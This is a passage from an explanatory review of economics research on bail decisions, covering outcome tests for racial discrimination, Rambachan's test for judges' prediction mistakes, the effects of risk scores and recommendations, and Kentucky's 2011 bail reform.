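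Arnold, Dobbie and Yang also favour an explanation based on mistaken beliefs, specifically stereotypes. They draw on a theory in which people exaggerate whatever distinguishes one group from another. Black defendants were 1.2 times as likely as white defendants to be among the riskiest 5%, and a judge who exaggerated this difference would overestimate the risk of Black defendants as a group. Judges released 68.8% of Black defendants, and the researchers calculated that 70.8% would go free under the threshold for white defendants. Judges would produce the lower rate if they believed that the average risk of Black defendants was 28.8% instead of the true 23.5%. A fairly modest exaggeration would therefore be enough to explain the gap, but the calculation doesn't show that judges held such beliefs, because the researchers chose the amount of exaggeration to fit the release rates.

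Their other evidence compares groups of judges. White and Black judges had similar estimated levels of bias against Black defendants, which fits a shared stereotype better than racial hostility, although the estimates were imprecise. Among Miami judges with little experience of bail hearings, the gap at the margin was 48.7 points, while experienced judges showed no statistically significant bias. Experience might correct a false belief more readily than dislike, but the difference between experienced and inexperienced judges could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). The New York study found that newly appointed judges discriminated less than others, although it measured discrimination differently.

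### A judge who releases everyone

A judge can pass Becker's test and still jail harmless Black defendants more often than harmless white ones. In the invented example, about 79 of the 100 white defendants and 70 of the 100 Black defendants are harmless, meaning they would come to court if released. The judge with one threshold releases 74 of those 79 (94%) and 60 of those 70 (86%). This judge dislikes no one and has no false beliefs, but can't see who is harmless, and more of the harmless Black defendants resemble people who fail to come to court.

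To count this kind of harm as well, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull define discrimination as a difference in release rates between Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. This follows the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, regardless of intent. They study 595,186 New York cases and 268 judges, and count both missed hearings and rearrests as misconduct.

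Because of the selective labels problem, the researchers couldn't check how each jailed defendant would have behaved. But they needed only each group's average risk, meaning the share of all its defendants who would commit misconduct if released. They could measure this directly if a randomly assigned judge released everybody.

No judge releases every defendant, so the researchers extrapolated from the judges who came closest. Suppose that judges who release 70% of white defendants see misconduct by 26% of those they release, judges who release 80% see 29%, and judges who release 90% see 32%. A straight line through these points reaches 35% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimate of white defendants' average risk. In the real data, the researchers' preferred version of this method, which allows the line to curve, gave an average risk of 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black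 defendants. Where courts use risk scores, researchers can repeat the extrapolation at each score level.

The rest is arithmetic. The citywide averages, scaled to 1,000 defendants of each race, give a rough version of it.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no misconduct | 563 | 464 |
| Released, misconduct | 204 | 231 |
| Would behave well if released (estimate) | 654 | 564 |
| Would commit misconduct if released (estimate) | 346 | 436 |
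| Release rate among those who would behave well | 86% | 82% |
| Release rate among those who would commit misconduct | 59% | 53% |

Judges released white defendants more often in both bottom rows. Weighting the two gaps by how common each kind of defendant is gives an overall gap of about 4.7 points, out of a raw difference of 7.2. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull compared cases within the same court and shift, which reduced the raw difference to 6.8 points. They attributed 4.2 of these points (62%) to discrimination, and the share rose to 79% with two other ways of drawing the line. The rest of the gap reflects differences in risk. By their most cautious estimate, 87% of the judges discriminated against Black defendants.

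To check the extrapolation, the researchers tried it on predicted misconduct, which they could calculate from recorded characteristics for all defendants, including those who were jailed. The extrapolated averages came close to the true ones. They also calculated that, if the average risk of white defendants is 34.6%, that of Black defendants would have to be 51.6% for the discrimination to disappear. That difference is nearly twice the estimated 9 points. The records alone can't exclude it, but it would mean that almost every jailed Black defendant would have committed misconduct if released.

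The finding also depends on what counts as a legitimate reason to jail someone. The study takes each group's risk as given, including any part that comes from heavier policing or from discrimination in housing and work. It doesn't control for the charge or criminal record, since judges may discriminate by giving these more weight than they deserve. Adding these controls reduced the estimated discrimination by 17%.

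To find out why the judges discriminated, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull needed a more detailed model, in which each judge sees a noisy signal of risk and judges vary in skill as well as leniency. They estimate that, at the margin of release, 65.1% of white defendants and 57.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. The difference of 7.4 points is much smaller than in Miami and only just statistically significant. If the judges' beliefs were accurate, they considered a needless detention about 1.9 times as bad as misconduct for white defendants and about 1.4 times as bad for Black defendants. The estimates also show accurate statistical discrimination, which Becker's test would have missed. These results depend on assumptions about the shape of the noise and the spread of skill among judges, so they are less secure than the finding that discrimination exists.

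### A judge who cares about more than risk

Canay and colleagues show that omitted payoff bias can make Becker's test give the wrong answer even if researchers know the marginal defendants' outcomes perfectly.

Suppose a judge ignores race but releases people who care for a sick relative up to a risk of 50%, and everyone else up to 30%. At every level of risk, half of the defendants of each race are carers. Among white defendants, risks near 30% are three times as common as risks near 50%, while among Black defendants they are equally common. The average failure rate is then 35% for marginal white defendants and 40% for marginal Black defendants. The test would therefore indicate bias against white defendants, even though the judge ignores race. Canay and colleagues prove that such errors can go in any direction, and that the test can even indicate bias against one group when the judge is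 biased against the other. The test is valid in their sense only if the threshold, which may differ between judges and between races, doesn't vary with anything else that researchers can't observe.

The dispute is partly about what "bias" means. Canay and colleagues compare defendants who are alike in everything except race. An early version of their paper led Arnold, Dobbie and Yang to correct their own formal definition in the 2020 appendix. The corrected definition compares the thresholds for Black and white defendants at the margin, even if those defendants differ in other ways. Under Hull's definition, the judge who spares carers is racially biased, because no accurate prediction of misconduct with a single threshold could produce those decisions. This is a strange description of someone who ignores race, but it makes more sense if the law tells judges to consider only risk, and one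 race is jailed more often because they consider something else.

In Miami and Philadelphia, recorded differences between Black and white defendants don't seem to explain the gap at the margin. When the researchers reweighted the cases so that the two groups had the same recorded characteristics, the gap was 23.8 points, about the same as before. Unrecorded characteristics, such as caring for a relative, could still explain it, because reweighting can't adjust for them.

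### Marginal defendants without a rota

Comparing lenient and strict judges takes a lot of data, and many courts don't assign cases by rotation. Grau and Vergara (2020), in *An Observational Implementation of the Outcome Test*, propose a method that doesn't need random assignment. They use court records to predict each defendant's chance of release, then select the defendants whom judges released despite a low predicted chance. These defendants are the most likely to have been close calls, so Grau and Vergara use them to compare misconduct rates between groups.

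They applied this prediction-based outcome test to the Mapuche, the largest indigenous group in Chile, using records covering more than 95% of the country's criminal cases from 2008 to 2017. Marginal Mapuche defendants were between 3 and 16 percentage points less likely to commit misconduct than other marginal defendants, depending on how the researchers identified Mapuche defendants and set up the test. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang's method gave estimates that were too imprecise to be useful for Mapuche defendants. Its estimates for non-Mapuche defendants were precise, and the two methods gave similar misconduct rates at the margin for that group.

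The main weakness of the prediction-based test is that judges may know things the data don't record. A defendant with a bad record may be released because of something very reassuring that came out at the hearing, in which case the decision was not close. Grau and Vergara must therefore assume that unrecorded facts affect release in a fairly regular way, and they offer checks on this assumption. Between a third and a half of the gap they found arose because Mapuche defendants tended to come before courts with stricter judges, so their result doesn't mean that each judge held the two groups to different standards.

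### Giving a biased judge a risk score

If judges' mistaken beliefs cause the disparity, an accurate risk score might correct those beliefs. Designers often leave race out of a score to make it fairer, and this reduces disparities when the score alone determines the decision. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that leaving race out can instead increase disparities when a human with biased beliefs makes the decision.

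A judge might believe that, among defendants with a certain record, Black defendants have a risk of 0.50 and white defendants 0.30, when the true risk is 0.40 for both. If the two groups are equally large, the judge already believes that the average risk is 0.40. A score that ignores race is 0.40 for everyone with this record, so it doesn't change the judge's beliefs about either group. A score calculated separately by race is also 0.40 for each group, but it contradicts the judge's beliefs about both. If the judge gives equal weight to this score and their earlier beliefs, their estimates become 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.35 for white defendants.

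| | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's belief without a score | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| With a score that ignores race | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| With a score calculated by race | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The result depends on the source of the bias. A judge with accurate beliefs and a lower risk threshold for jailing Black defendants would learn nothing from either score and would jail people as before. The model also doesn't account for possible legal or ethical reasons to keep race out of a score.

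Gillis and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory experiment on gender. Participants estimated how well people had done on a maths test, given their age, gender and education and the average score of similar test-takers. For some participants this average combined men and women, and for others it covered only the person's own gender. With the combined average, participants rated women lower than men overall, although the women had done better. With separate averages, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. These results were preliminary, and the mistake was subtler than the one in the model. Participants misunderstood how the relationship of age and education to maths performance differed between men and women, but they did not rate women below men with similar profiles.

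## Whether any preferences could explain New York judges' decisions

Becker's outcome test can't distinguish a judge who cares less about jailing Black defendants from one who overestimates their risk. Rambachan asks more broadly whether any way of weighing errors against each other, combined with any private information, would make a judge's decisions reasonable. If not, the judge is probably wrong about risk.

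Rambachan uses the same New York City records as Kleinberg and colleagues, who pooled the judges and so had to assume that all of them weighed errors the same way and had the same private information. Rambachan tests each judge separately, so his result holds even if some judges are far more lenient than others or far better at assessing defendants.

### What the judge may want and know

In Rambachan's model, a judge knows a defendant's recorded characteristics and may learn more at the hearing. The judge forms a belief about how likely the defendant is to miss court, then follows the threshold rule and releases the defendant if the perceived risk is below D/(D + R).

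The researcher divides the recorded characteristics into two sets, x₀ and x₁. Characteristics in x₀ may affect the error costs in any way. If x₀ contains race and age, for example, the judge may have a different threshold for every combination of the two. Under the exclusion restriction, characteristics in x₁, such as the defendant's criminal record, may change the judge's beliefs about risk but not the error costs.

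The model puts no limits on how much private information the judge has. The judge may learn nothing in court or exactly who will abscond, and may learn more about some kinds of defendants than others. But private information may affect only the judge's beliefs, as is also true of the characteristics in x₁.

For a judge's beliefs to count as accurate here, they only have to match the true failure rate on average within each group of defendants who share the same recorded characteristics. Researchers can't determine that rate exactly because of the selective labels problem, so any average within the range of possible rates counts as accurate. If no combination of error costs and private information can reconcile a judge's decisions with accurate beliefs, Rambachan says that the judge is making systematic prediction mistakes.

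### Comparing released and detained defendants

A judge applies one threshold, t, to all defendants who share the same x₀, and releases only those whose perceived risk is at most t. Among these defendants, the average perceived risk of those released in any category is therefore at most t. If the judge's beliefs are accurate, that average is their actual failure rate. By the same reasoning, the detained defendants in any category would have failed at a rate of at least t. So no category of released defendants should fail more often than any category of detained defendants would have.

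Since the failure rate of detained defendants is unknown, the test uses the highest rate that the evidence allows. Let μ₁(x₀, x₁) be the failure rate of released defendants in a category, and let μ̄₀(x₀, x₁) be the highest possible failure rate of the detained ones. Rambachan's main theorem is that some error costs and some private information can explain the judge's decisions if and only if, for every x₀,

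max μ₁(x₀, x₁) ≤ min μ̄₀(x₀, x₁),

where the maximum is over all categories in which the judge released someone and the minimum is over all categories in which the judge detained someone.

The argument above shows why a judge with accurate beliefs must satisfy this condition. The condition is also sufficient. To see why, pick any threshold t between its two sides. Suppose that the judge gets either a good or a bad impression of each defendant in court and releases exactly those who make a good one, and that the detained defendants would have failed at the highest possible rate. A good impression then indicates a risk of at most t and a bad one a risk of at least t, so the judge is right to release the first group and detain the second. This story may be far-fetched, but the records can't rule it out, so they can't prove that the judge made a mistake.

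In an invented example, two judges, K and L, each hear the cases of 100 defendants with short criminal records and 100 with long ones, all of the same race and age. The most lenient judges in the same court release 95 of every 100 defendants with short records, of whom 11 fail to appear, so at most 16 of the 100 would fail if all were released. They release 80 of every 100 with long records, of whom 40 fail, so at most 60 would fail.

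| | Released | Failed to appear | Failure rate of released | Highest possible failure rate of detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge K, short records | 80 | 8 | 10% | 40% (8 of 20) |
| Judge K, long records | 50 | 15 | 30% | 90% (45 of 50) |
| Judge L, short records | 80 | 8 | 10% | 40% (8 of 20) |
| Judge L, long records | 50 | 25 | 50% | 70% (35 of 50) |

Judge K passes the test because the highest failure rate among K's released defendants is 30%, which is below the lowest limit for detained defendants, 40%. Judge L fails because half of the released defendants with long records missed court, while at most 40% of the detained defendants with short records would have.

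Suppose Judge L had jailed ten more of the defendants with long records, chosen at random, and released ten of the jailed defendants with short records. On average, this would have prevented five failures and caused at most four. It would also have added five needless detentions and removed at least six. The swap would have reduced both kinds of mistake, so it would have been an improvement however L weighed one against the other.

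For a judge who passes, the same inequality limits what the error costs can be:

max μ₁(x₀, x₁) ≤ D/(D + R) ≤ min μ̄₀(x₀, x₁).

Judge K's threshold must be between 0.30 and 0.40, so D:R is between 3:7 and 2:3. This means K considers a missed hearing 1.5 to 2.3 times as bad as a needless detention.

These limits are correct only if the judge's beliefs are accurate, and passing the test doesn't show that they are. Judges A and B, from the opening example, make the same decisions, although only A perceives risk accurately. If A passes, so does B, and the limits will contain A's ratio of 2:3 but may not contain B's true ratio of 1:3. The test can detect only mistakes that lead a judge to rank defendants wrongly.

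### Why the test needs two assumptions

Without an exclusion restriction, Judge L's decisions are easy to defend. L may have a threshold of 0.35 for defendants with short records and 0.60 for those with long ones. That would mean L minds needless detention more when the defendant has a long record, which is a strange preference but consistent with the data.

Rambachan's first impossibility result generalises this defence. If every recorded characteristic may affect the error costs, each category of defendants has its own threshold, and the test can compare released defendants only with detained defendants in the same category. The judge then passes if the detained defendants in each category could have been at least as risky as the released ones. This condition is easy to meet, because it requires only that the judge's private information could have been of some use.

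The other impossibility result concerns the missing outcomes. If we keep the exclusion restriction but know nothing about how detained defendants would have behaved, every judge passes. All 20 of the people with short records whom Judge L jailed might have been about to flee, and L might have known it. In every category, the failure rate among detained defendants could be as high as 100%, and the rate among released defendants cannot exceed that.

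To find a mistake, researchers therefore need both an exclusion restriction and some limit on the missing outcomes. They need both even if they know that the judge cares only about missed hearings, which rules out omitted payoff bias.

The limit on the missing outcomes can come from the rota, by the same subtraction as in the earlier example of a lenient and a strict judge. If all 100 of Judge L's defendants with long records were released, at most 60 would fail. Of the 50 whom L released, 25 failed, so at most 35 of the 50 whom L jailed would have failed. This method requires neither the strong assumption behind the Miami and Philadelphia results nor extrapolation to a judge who releases everybody.

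An exclusion restriction is harder to justify, because it is a claim about what judges care about. Rambachan suggests that researchers can follow established practice in their field, as studies of medical testing do when they assume that a missed diagnosis is equally bad for every patient. They can also appeal to law or ethics, and exclude characteristics that should not affect how a judge weighs errors. But a judge who fails a test based on such a restriction may simply have preferences the law forbids, rather than mistaken beliefs about risk. Finally, researchers can try several restrictions and see whether the conclusion changes, as Rambachan does for New York.

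### When beliefs may be wrong

If a judge fails the test, the next step is to find out how the judge's beliefs are wrong. Rambachan drops the assumption of accurate beliefs but keeps the exclusion restriction. He also assumes the judge draws the right conclusions from private information, so any mistake is about the average risk of each category.

It is easiest to follow the method in odds. A risk p has odds of p/(1 − p), so a risk of 4/5 has odds of 4. Let δ(x) be the judge's perceived odds for category x divided by the true odds. The judge releases a defendant when the perceived odds are at most D/R, which is the same as releasing when the true odds are at most (D/R)/δ(x). A mistaken belief therefore has the same effect as moving the threshold for that category. If τ(x) is this shifted threshold, measured in true risk, then

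τ(x)/(1 − τ(x)) = (D/R)/δ(x).

As before, τ(x) must lie between the failure rate of the released defendants in the category and the highest possible failure rate of the detained ones. Now compare a riskier category x with a safer category x′ that has the same error costs. D/R cancels out:

δ(x)/δ(x′) = [τ(x′)/(1 − τ(x′))] / [τ(x)/(1 − τ(x))].

If this ratio is below 1, the judge underreacts and sees less difference between the two categories than there is. If it is above 1, the judge overreacts and exaggerates the difference.

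Rambachan gives an example in which the true risks are 4/5 and 1/5, but the judge believes they are 2/3 and 1/3. The true odds are 4 and 1/4, which differ by a factor of 16. The judge's odds are 2 and 1/2, which differ by a factor of only 4. The ratio of the judge's factor to the true one is 4/16, or 1/4, so the judge underreacts. Beliefs of 3/4 and 3/7 give the same ratio, because their odds of 3 and 3/4 also differ by a factor of 4. The ratio is therefore the same for a judge whose errors are equally large for both categories, as in the first case, and for one who is nearly right about the riskier category but far too pessimistic about the safer one.

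For Judge L, τ is between 10% and 40% for defendants with short records and between 50% and 70% for those with long ones. The ratio is therefore between about 0.05 and 0.67, so L must be underreacting to criminal records if the exclusion restriction holds. For Judge K, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1.56, so K may be underreacting to records, overreacting to them, or judging them accurately.

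This works only because criminal records affect beliefs and not error costs. The economists Martin and Marx had shown, as Rambachan notes, that without such a characteristic even laboratory data on choices can't separate preferences from prior beliefs. Because D/R cancels, the method can compare a judge's beliefs about two categories but can't measure the error costs themselves, such as how bad the judge thinks a missed hearing is.

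### Twenty-five judges

Rambachan's main sample has 569,256 cases involving Black and white defendants, heard by 265 judges. He tested the 25 judges who heard the most cases. Each heard at least 5,000, and together they heard 243,118.

Sorting these defendants by every recorded characteristic would leave too few cases in each category. Even if each characteristic had only two values, the main sample would have 134,062 categories, with about four cases in each. Rambachan instead trained a model to predict missed hearings, using defendants released by judges outside the 25. Within each group that shared the same error costs, he sorted defendants into ten bands of predicted risk. The model ranked defendants by risk almost as well as the algorithm of Kleinberg and colleagues, scoring 69% on the same measure, compared with 71% for theirs.

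Merging categories into bands can't make an accurate judge fail the test. If the released defendants in every category have a failure rate below the threshold, so does any mixture of them. But merging can hide mistakes within a band, so some judges who passed might have failed with finer categories.

For each judge, Rambachan compared released defendants in the five riskier bands with detained defendants in the five safer ones. He repeated the test under four exclusion restrictions and divided age into two groups, 25 and under and over 25.

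| What may affect the error costs | Judges who fail | Judges who fail after correction |
|---|---|---|
| No characteristics | 12 (48%) | 6 (24%) |
| Race | 12 (48%) | 6 (24%) |
| Race and age | 12 (48%) | 5 (20%) |
| Race and felony charge | 14 (56%) | 8 (32%) |

The correction accounts for testing 25 judges. At the usual 5% level, about one in 20 accurate judges could fail the test by chance, so a few of the 12 who failed may be accurate. The correction limits the chance that even one accurate judge fails to 5%. The corrected figures are therefore conservative lower limits, and the true number of inaccurate judges could be much higher.

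More judges fail when the test lets the charge affect how bad they consider each kind of error, even though more flexible preferences should make decisions easier to explain. This is probably because Rambachan rebuilt the risk bands for each version of the test. Separating felonies from lesser charges produces different bands, which can reveal mistakes that don't show up in the others.

Rambachan and Ludwig report the same rates in their 2024 report for the University of Chicago Crime Lab, and the abstract of Rambachan's journal article (2024) also gives "at least 20%". The article's wording is "at least 20% of judges", but strictly the figure applies to the 25 busiest, who may not be typical of the other 240. It is the share of judges who make detectable mistakes. A news story, Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, wrongly reported it as meaning that algorithms would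 be 20% more accurate than judges.

The result doesn't depend much on how the researchers define the decision or the outcome. When Rambachan and Ludwig treated the decision as a choice between release without conditions and setting bail, between 32% and 52% of the judges failed after correction, depending on the exclusion restriction. When they counted rearrests as well as missed hearings, between 64% and 92% failed. When they allowed judges to weigh missed hearings, non-violent crime and violent crime separately, the failure rates were the same as in the table. So concern about violence doesn't seem to explain the results, which agrees with what Kleinberg and colleagues found using a different method.

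The result doesn't depend on the rota either. Rambachan and Ludwig replaced the limits it provided with a direct assumption about how many times riskier detained defendants could be than released ones. A large share of judges still failed the test across a range of assumed multiples.

### Too little reaction at the extremes

For the judges who failed, Rambachan compared the judges' beliefs about the riskiest tenth of defendants with their beliefs about the safest tenth. Some of the estimates were too imprecise to be useful. All the others were below 1, with confidence intervals that excluded accurate beliefs. These judges acted as if the most and least risky defendants were more alike than they are.

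This fits the earlier finding that New York judges released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants. It is also compatible with the theory that judges hold exaggerated stereotypes about Black defendants, because a judge can exaggerate the difference between two races and still pay too little attention to differences within each race. Rambachan's test compares only defendants of the same race, except in the version where no characteristic affects the error costs.

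The judges might underreact because they overlook some information in a defendant's file. They might also be unsure how much weight to give the information and cautiously keep their estimates close to the average. Rambachan mentions both possibilities but doesn't test them.

For every judge who failed, the largest misranking involved defendants in the two riskiest or two safest bands. It involved Black defendants for 9 of 12 judges when race and age could affect the error costs, and for 13 of 14 when race and felony charge could. The judges therefore had particular trouble ranking Black defendants by risk, but that doesn't mean they treated them more harshly than white defendants.

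When Rambachan and Ludwig tested only the middle of the risk distribution, every judge passed, but this is weak evidence that judges assess ordinary defendants well. Defendants in the middle bands have similar risks, so even a judge who ranks them badly may not produce a gap large enough to detect.

Judges who make these mistakes make them often. Rambachan and Ludwig calculated the smallest share of each judge's cases that must be excluded before some error costs could explain the rest. For the median judge who failed, this share was 31% when error costs could depend on race and age, and 24% when they could depend on race and felony charge. Across individual judges, it ranged from 6% to 46%.

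The estimate of the harm is less convincing. It equates the median judge's mistakes with a difference of 9.9 percentage points in the rate at which released defendants fail to appear, when judges may weigh errors differently by race and age. That rate was 14.6% among defendants released by the 25 judges, so correcting the mistakes would be worth as much as preventing about two-thirds of all failures to appear. The calculation finds a loss large enough to cover every decision in a risk band and applies it to the whole band, including correct decisions, so the result is closer to a worst case than to an average.

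Rambachan infers beliefs from choices, whereas Harrington, Murdock and Shaffer (2026), in *Prediction Errors, Incarceration, and Violent Crime*, surveyed prosecutors about how often people of different ages and criminal histories are rearrested for violence. The prosecutors underestimated how much rearrest declines with age and overestimated how much it increases with criminal history. A single comparison of high-risk and low-risk defendants would not reveal these opposite errors.

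The survey also linked these beliefs to outcomes in the prosecutors' cases, which courts had assigned quasi-randomly. Prosecutors' beliefs predicted whom they helped to incarcerate, and the cases of prosecutors with more accurate beliefs had both less incarceration and less violent rearrest. This is good evidence that mistaken beliefs about risk can affect decisions in criminal courts, though it concerns prosecutors and violent rearrest rather than bail judges and missed hearings.

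### Mistaken beliefs or unusual preferences

A judge can fail Rambachan's test because the exclusion restriction is wrong, even if the judge's beliefs are accurate. The test therefore rejects a combination of assumptions and can't show which of them is false.

Unrecorded family circumstances could threaten Rambachan and Ludwig's conclusions in more cases than the one they describe, where the circumstances make a defendant more likely to miss court and also make the judge more reluctant to detain that defendant. Suppose the judge from the earlier example, who releases people who care for a sick relative up to a risk of 50% and everyone else up to 30%, sees two categories of defendants. Everyone in one category has a risk of 40%, everyone in the other has a risk of 35%, and half the people in each are carers.

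| | Risk of everyone in the category | Carers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer records | 40% | release | detain |
| Shorter records | 35% | release | detain |

The released defendants with longer records fail 40% of the time, while the detained defendants with shorter records would have failed only 35% of the time. If the limits on the missing outcomes are tight enough, the judge fails the test, even though the judge knows everyone's risk exactly and carers are no riskier than others in their category. This happens because the model assumes that private information doesn't affect the costs of errors, and for this judge it does.

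Some other preferences are less likely to explain the results because they would have the opposite effect. A judge who wanted to punish people for their past would detain defendants with long records at a lower level of risk, and so would appear to overreact to risk. Preferences could explain underreaction only if judges considered needless detention worse for high-risk defendants than for low-risk ones, or were especially reluctant to release some people who are likely to come to court.

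There are plausible reasons for both. A judge may see little point in jailing someone who keeps missing hearings because of homelessness or addiction. Few judges would want to release a defendant accused of a grave crime, even one with a clean record and a low risk of missing court. Dividing charges into felonies and lesser offences only partly accounts for this, because a murder and a drug sale can both be felonies. Accounting for judges' concern about future violence also helps, but a judge may hesitate to release someone because of the accusation itself.

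The limits on missing outcomes could also be wrong, since they depend on the rota. Rambachan and Ludwig ran 11 checks of the rota, and one, for young Black defendants, found a statistically significant relationship between defendants' characteristics and their judge's leniency (p = 0.039). The differences were tiny, and one such result in 11 could easily be chance, so this is a smaller worry than the exclusion restriction.

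Mistaken beliefs still seem the most likely explanation for much of the pattern. The judges failed the test under all four restrictions, and the prosecutor survey, which asked about beliefs directly, found mistaken ones. But the evidence that these judges' decisions don't fit a simple preference over race, age and charge is stronger than the evidence that any particular judge has misjudged risk.

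### Replacing some decisions or all of them

If a judge makes mistakes only about the most and least risky defendants, it might be better to automate those decisions and leave the rest to the judge. Rambachan compared this with automating all of a judge's decisions.

He imagined a policymaker who decides how bad each kind of error is and uses an algorithm that releases defendants accordingly. The algorithm's benefit depends partly on how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so he compared the algorithm's worst plausible result with the judge's.

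Letting an algorithm decide all the cases of the judges who failed the test gave better results for most weightings of needless detentions against missed hearings. But when the policymaker considered a needless detention between 0.3 and 0.8 times as bad as a missed hearing, full automation made no difference or made results worse, by as much as 25% for some weightings. That range includes 2:3 and 1:3, the ratios of Judges A and B.

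Full automation corrects judges' mistakes about the riskiest and safest defendants, but it discards whatever judges learned in court about everyone else. It also replaces the weights judges give to each type of error with the policymaker's, which can change how many people go to jail. At the ratios of these weights where automation did badly, the algorithm and the judges released similar shares of defendants. Some of its success at other ratios may therefore come from being more or less lenient than the judges, which a policymaker might achieve without an algorithm.

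Automating only the two riskiest and two safest bands did better. It was never worse than the judges' own decisions, however the two kinds of error were weighted, and for some weightings it was up to 20% better. The journal article's abstract describes this kind of replacement as one that "dominates the status quo".

That phrase is strong for a comparison of worst cases. The judge's worst case assumes that everyone they jailed would have come to court, while the algorithm's assumes that any of those people it releases would have fled. These assumptions can't both be true of the same defendants. An algorithm with the better worst case could therefore do worse than the judge in some scenarios, so it lacks the guarantee that Liu and colleagues give for their replacement rules. Rambachan also measured the benefit on the same cases used to choose which judges and risk bands to automate, which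 may make the benefit look larger than it would be in new cases.

For the judges who passed the test, full automation made outcomes worse over a range of error costs. Their private information seems to have helped more than the algorithm's consistency would have, at least when their error costs were close to the policymaker's. Courthouse News quotes the published article's conclusion that replacing judges completely "has ambiguous effects that depend on the policy maker's objective". Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist and critic of such algorithms, told the same outlet that when to jail people before trial is a philosophical and political question, and that there is no consensus on it for an algorithm to follow.

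Rambachan and Ludwig call automation a thought exercise, because in practice a judge would see the algorithm's prediction and still make the final decision. Their estimates assume the judge would follow the algorithm every time. The estimates also come from cases that ended before New York changed its bail laws in 2019, and judges now work under different rules about when they can set bail.

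## Kentucky and Virginia judges after risk scores arrived

Judges in Kentucky and Virginia have received real risk scores and been free to ignore them, unlike the judges in Rambachan and Ludwig's simulations. In a policy brief that uses the two states as case studies, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) argue that the effects of such tools depend on how judges use them. Kentucky is especially informative because it introduced scores first and recommendations later, so researchers can study the two separately.

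### Kentucky's new recommendation

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the version that took effect in March 2011, a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2 and a prior felony conviction added 1. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk and 14 to 24 high risk.

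Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court officer described the case to a judge over the phone. The officer could mention the risk level, but not the points it was based on. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money bail to be released.

Starting on June 8, 2011, Kentucky's House Bill 463 recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how risk was scored. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the pretrial officer a reason as brief as "flight risk".

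The legislature was asking judges for a big change. About 90% of cases were below the cutoff, but judges had been releasing only about a third of those defendants without money bail. To match existing practice, the recommendation would have had to cover only scores below 4 rather than all those below 14. The checklist could have supported either cutoff, so the choice reflected how bad the legislature considered needless detention.

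### Separating the recommendation from the score

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 initial bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. The new law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright left those offences out to keep the cases before and after the law comparable.

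The simplest comparison uses high-risk defendants as a control group, because they never got a recommendation. After the law, release without money bail rose 15 percentage points more for low- and moderate-risk defendants than for high-risk defendants, which is about half the starting rate of 31%.

A narrower comparison uses only cases close to the cutoff. Defendants with 13 and 14 points are about equally risky, but only those with 13 got the recommendation. The officer also described those with 13 as "moderate" risk and those with 14 as "high" risk, and those with 14 were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both of these differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the gap in release rates before the law from the gap after it.

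| | Gap in release without money bail at the cutoff |
|---|---|
| After the law | 12.7 points |
| Before the law | 6.5 points |
| Difference | 6.2 points |

Only 16% of defendants with 14 points went home without money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

Some of this increase may have occurred because the law also required officers to mention the risk level, which had been optional before. To estimate how often judges had already been hearing it, Albright compared release rates on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it. If the label has the same effect whenever judges hear it, they had been hearing it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9/9.9).

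Judges heard the "high" label in 80% of cases before the law, so its effect in the remaining 20% could account for part of the 6.2 points. At most, the label explains the whole 6.5-point gap before the law. Its full effect would then be 6.5/0.8, or about 8.1 points, and a fifth of that is 1.6 points. The recommendation itself therefore increased release without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30% to 40%.

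This range allows for uncertainty about the label but not for chance variation, which is considerable because the data cover less than three months before the law. Data on misdemeanour defendants with no risk points also support the result. These defendants were obviously low risk, so judges could hardly have learned anything new from the label, yet their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

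### Sharing the blame

Albright suggests that the recommendation changed how much a mistake could hurt judges. Judges mostly knew the risk levels already, so if the recommendation had only given them information, it should have had almost no effect. In this model, judges worry about their reputations, and only a failed release is a visible mistake. A recommendation to release reduces the harm to a judge's reputation from that mistake, because the judge can share the blame with the legislature.

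The data fit this explanation, but also others. Some judges may have thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, regardless of who would be blamed. Giving a reason for an override was also a small nuisance, which may matter in a phone call that lasts a few minutes. The recommendation may also have changed judges' beliefs about risk. The label "moderate" came without a probability, so a judge could have inferred from the new law that moderate-risk defendants were safer than the word suggests. This is less convincing for the defendants with no points. Court records can't show which explanation is right because they don't measure blame.

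Albright cites similar evidence from David Hausman's study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates fell by 50% after the agency's tool stopped recommending release. But the agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so the drop can't be attributed to the recommendations alone.

### How a recommendation changes the apparent error costs

McLaughlin and Spiess have a general model of preferences that depend on a recommendation. In the version described earlier, a judge faced an extra penalty for releasing someone against the tool's advice. The model also allows for a penalty in the other direction. Suppose that needlessly detaining someone costs the judge an extra amount Q if the tool had recommended release. Let p be the risk the judge perceives after hearing the recommendation. The judge then releases when

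pR < (1 − p)(D + Q),

which rearranges to

p < (D + Q) / (D + Q + R).

If the two mistakes are equally bad (D = R = 1), the threshold without a recommendation is 1/2. If Q is 1, a recommendation to release raises the threshold to 2/3. A judge who perceives a risk of 0.60 would therefore detain a defendant without the recommendation but release the same defendant with it.

The penalty may come from an institution, which might audit judges who depart from the recommendation, or it may be psychological. People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, and McLaughlin and Spiess show that this can produce such a penalty if the judge measures gains and losses against the recommended action.

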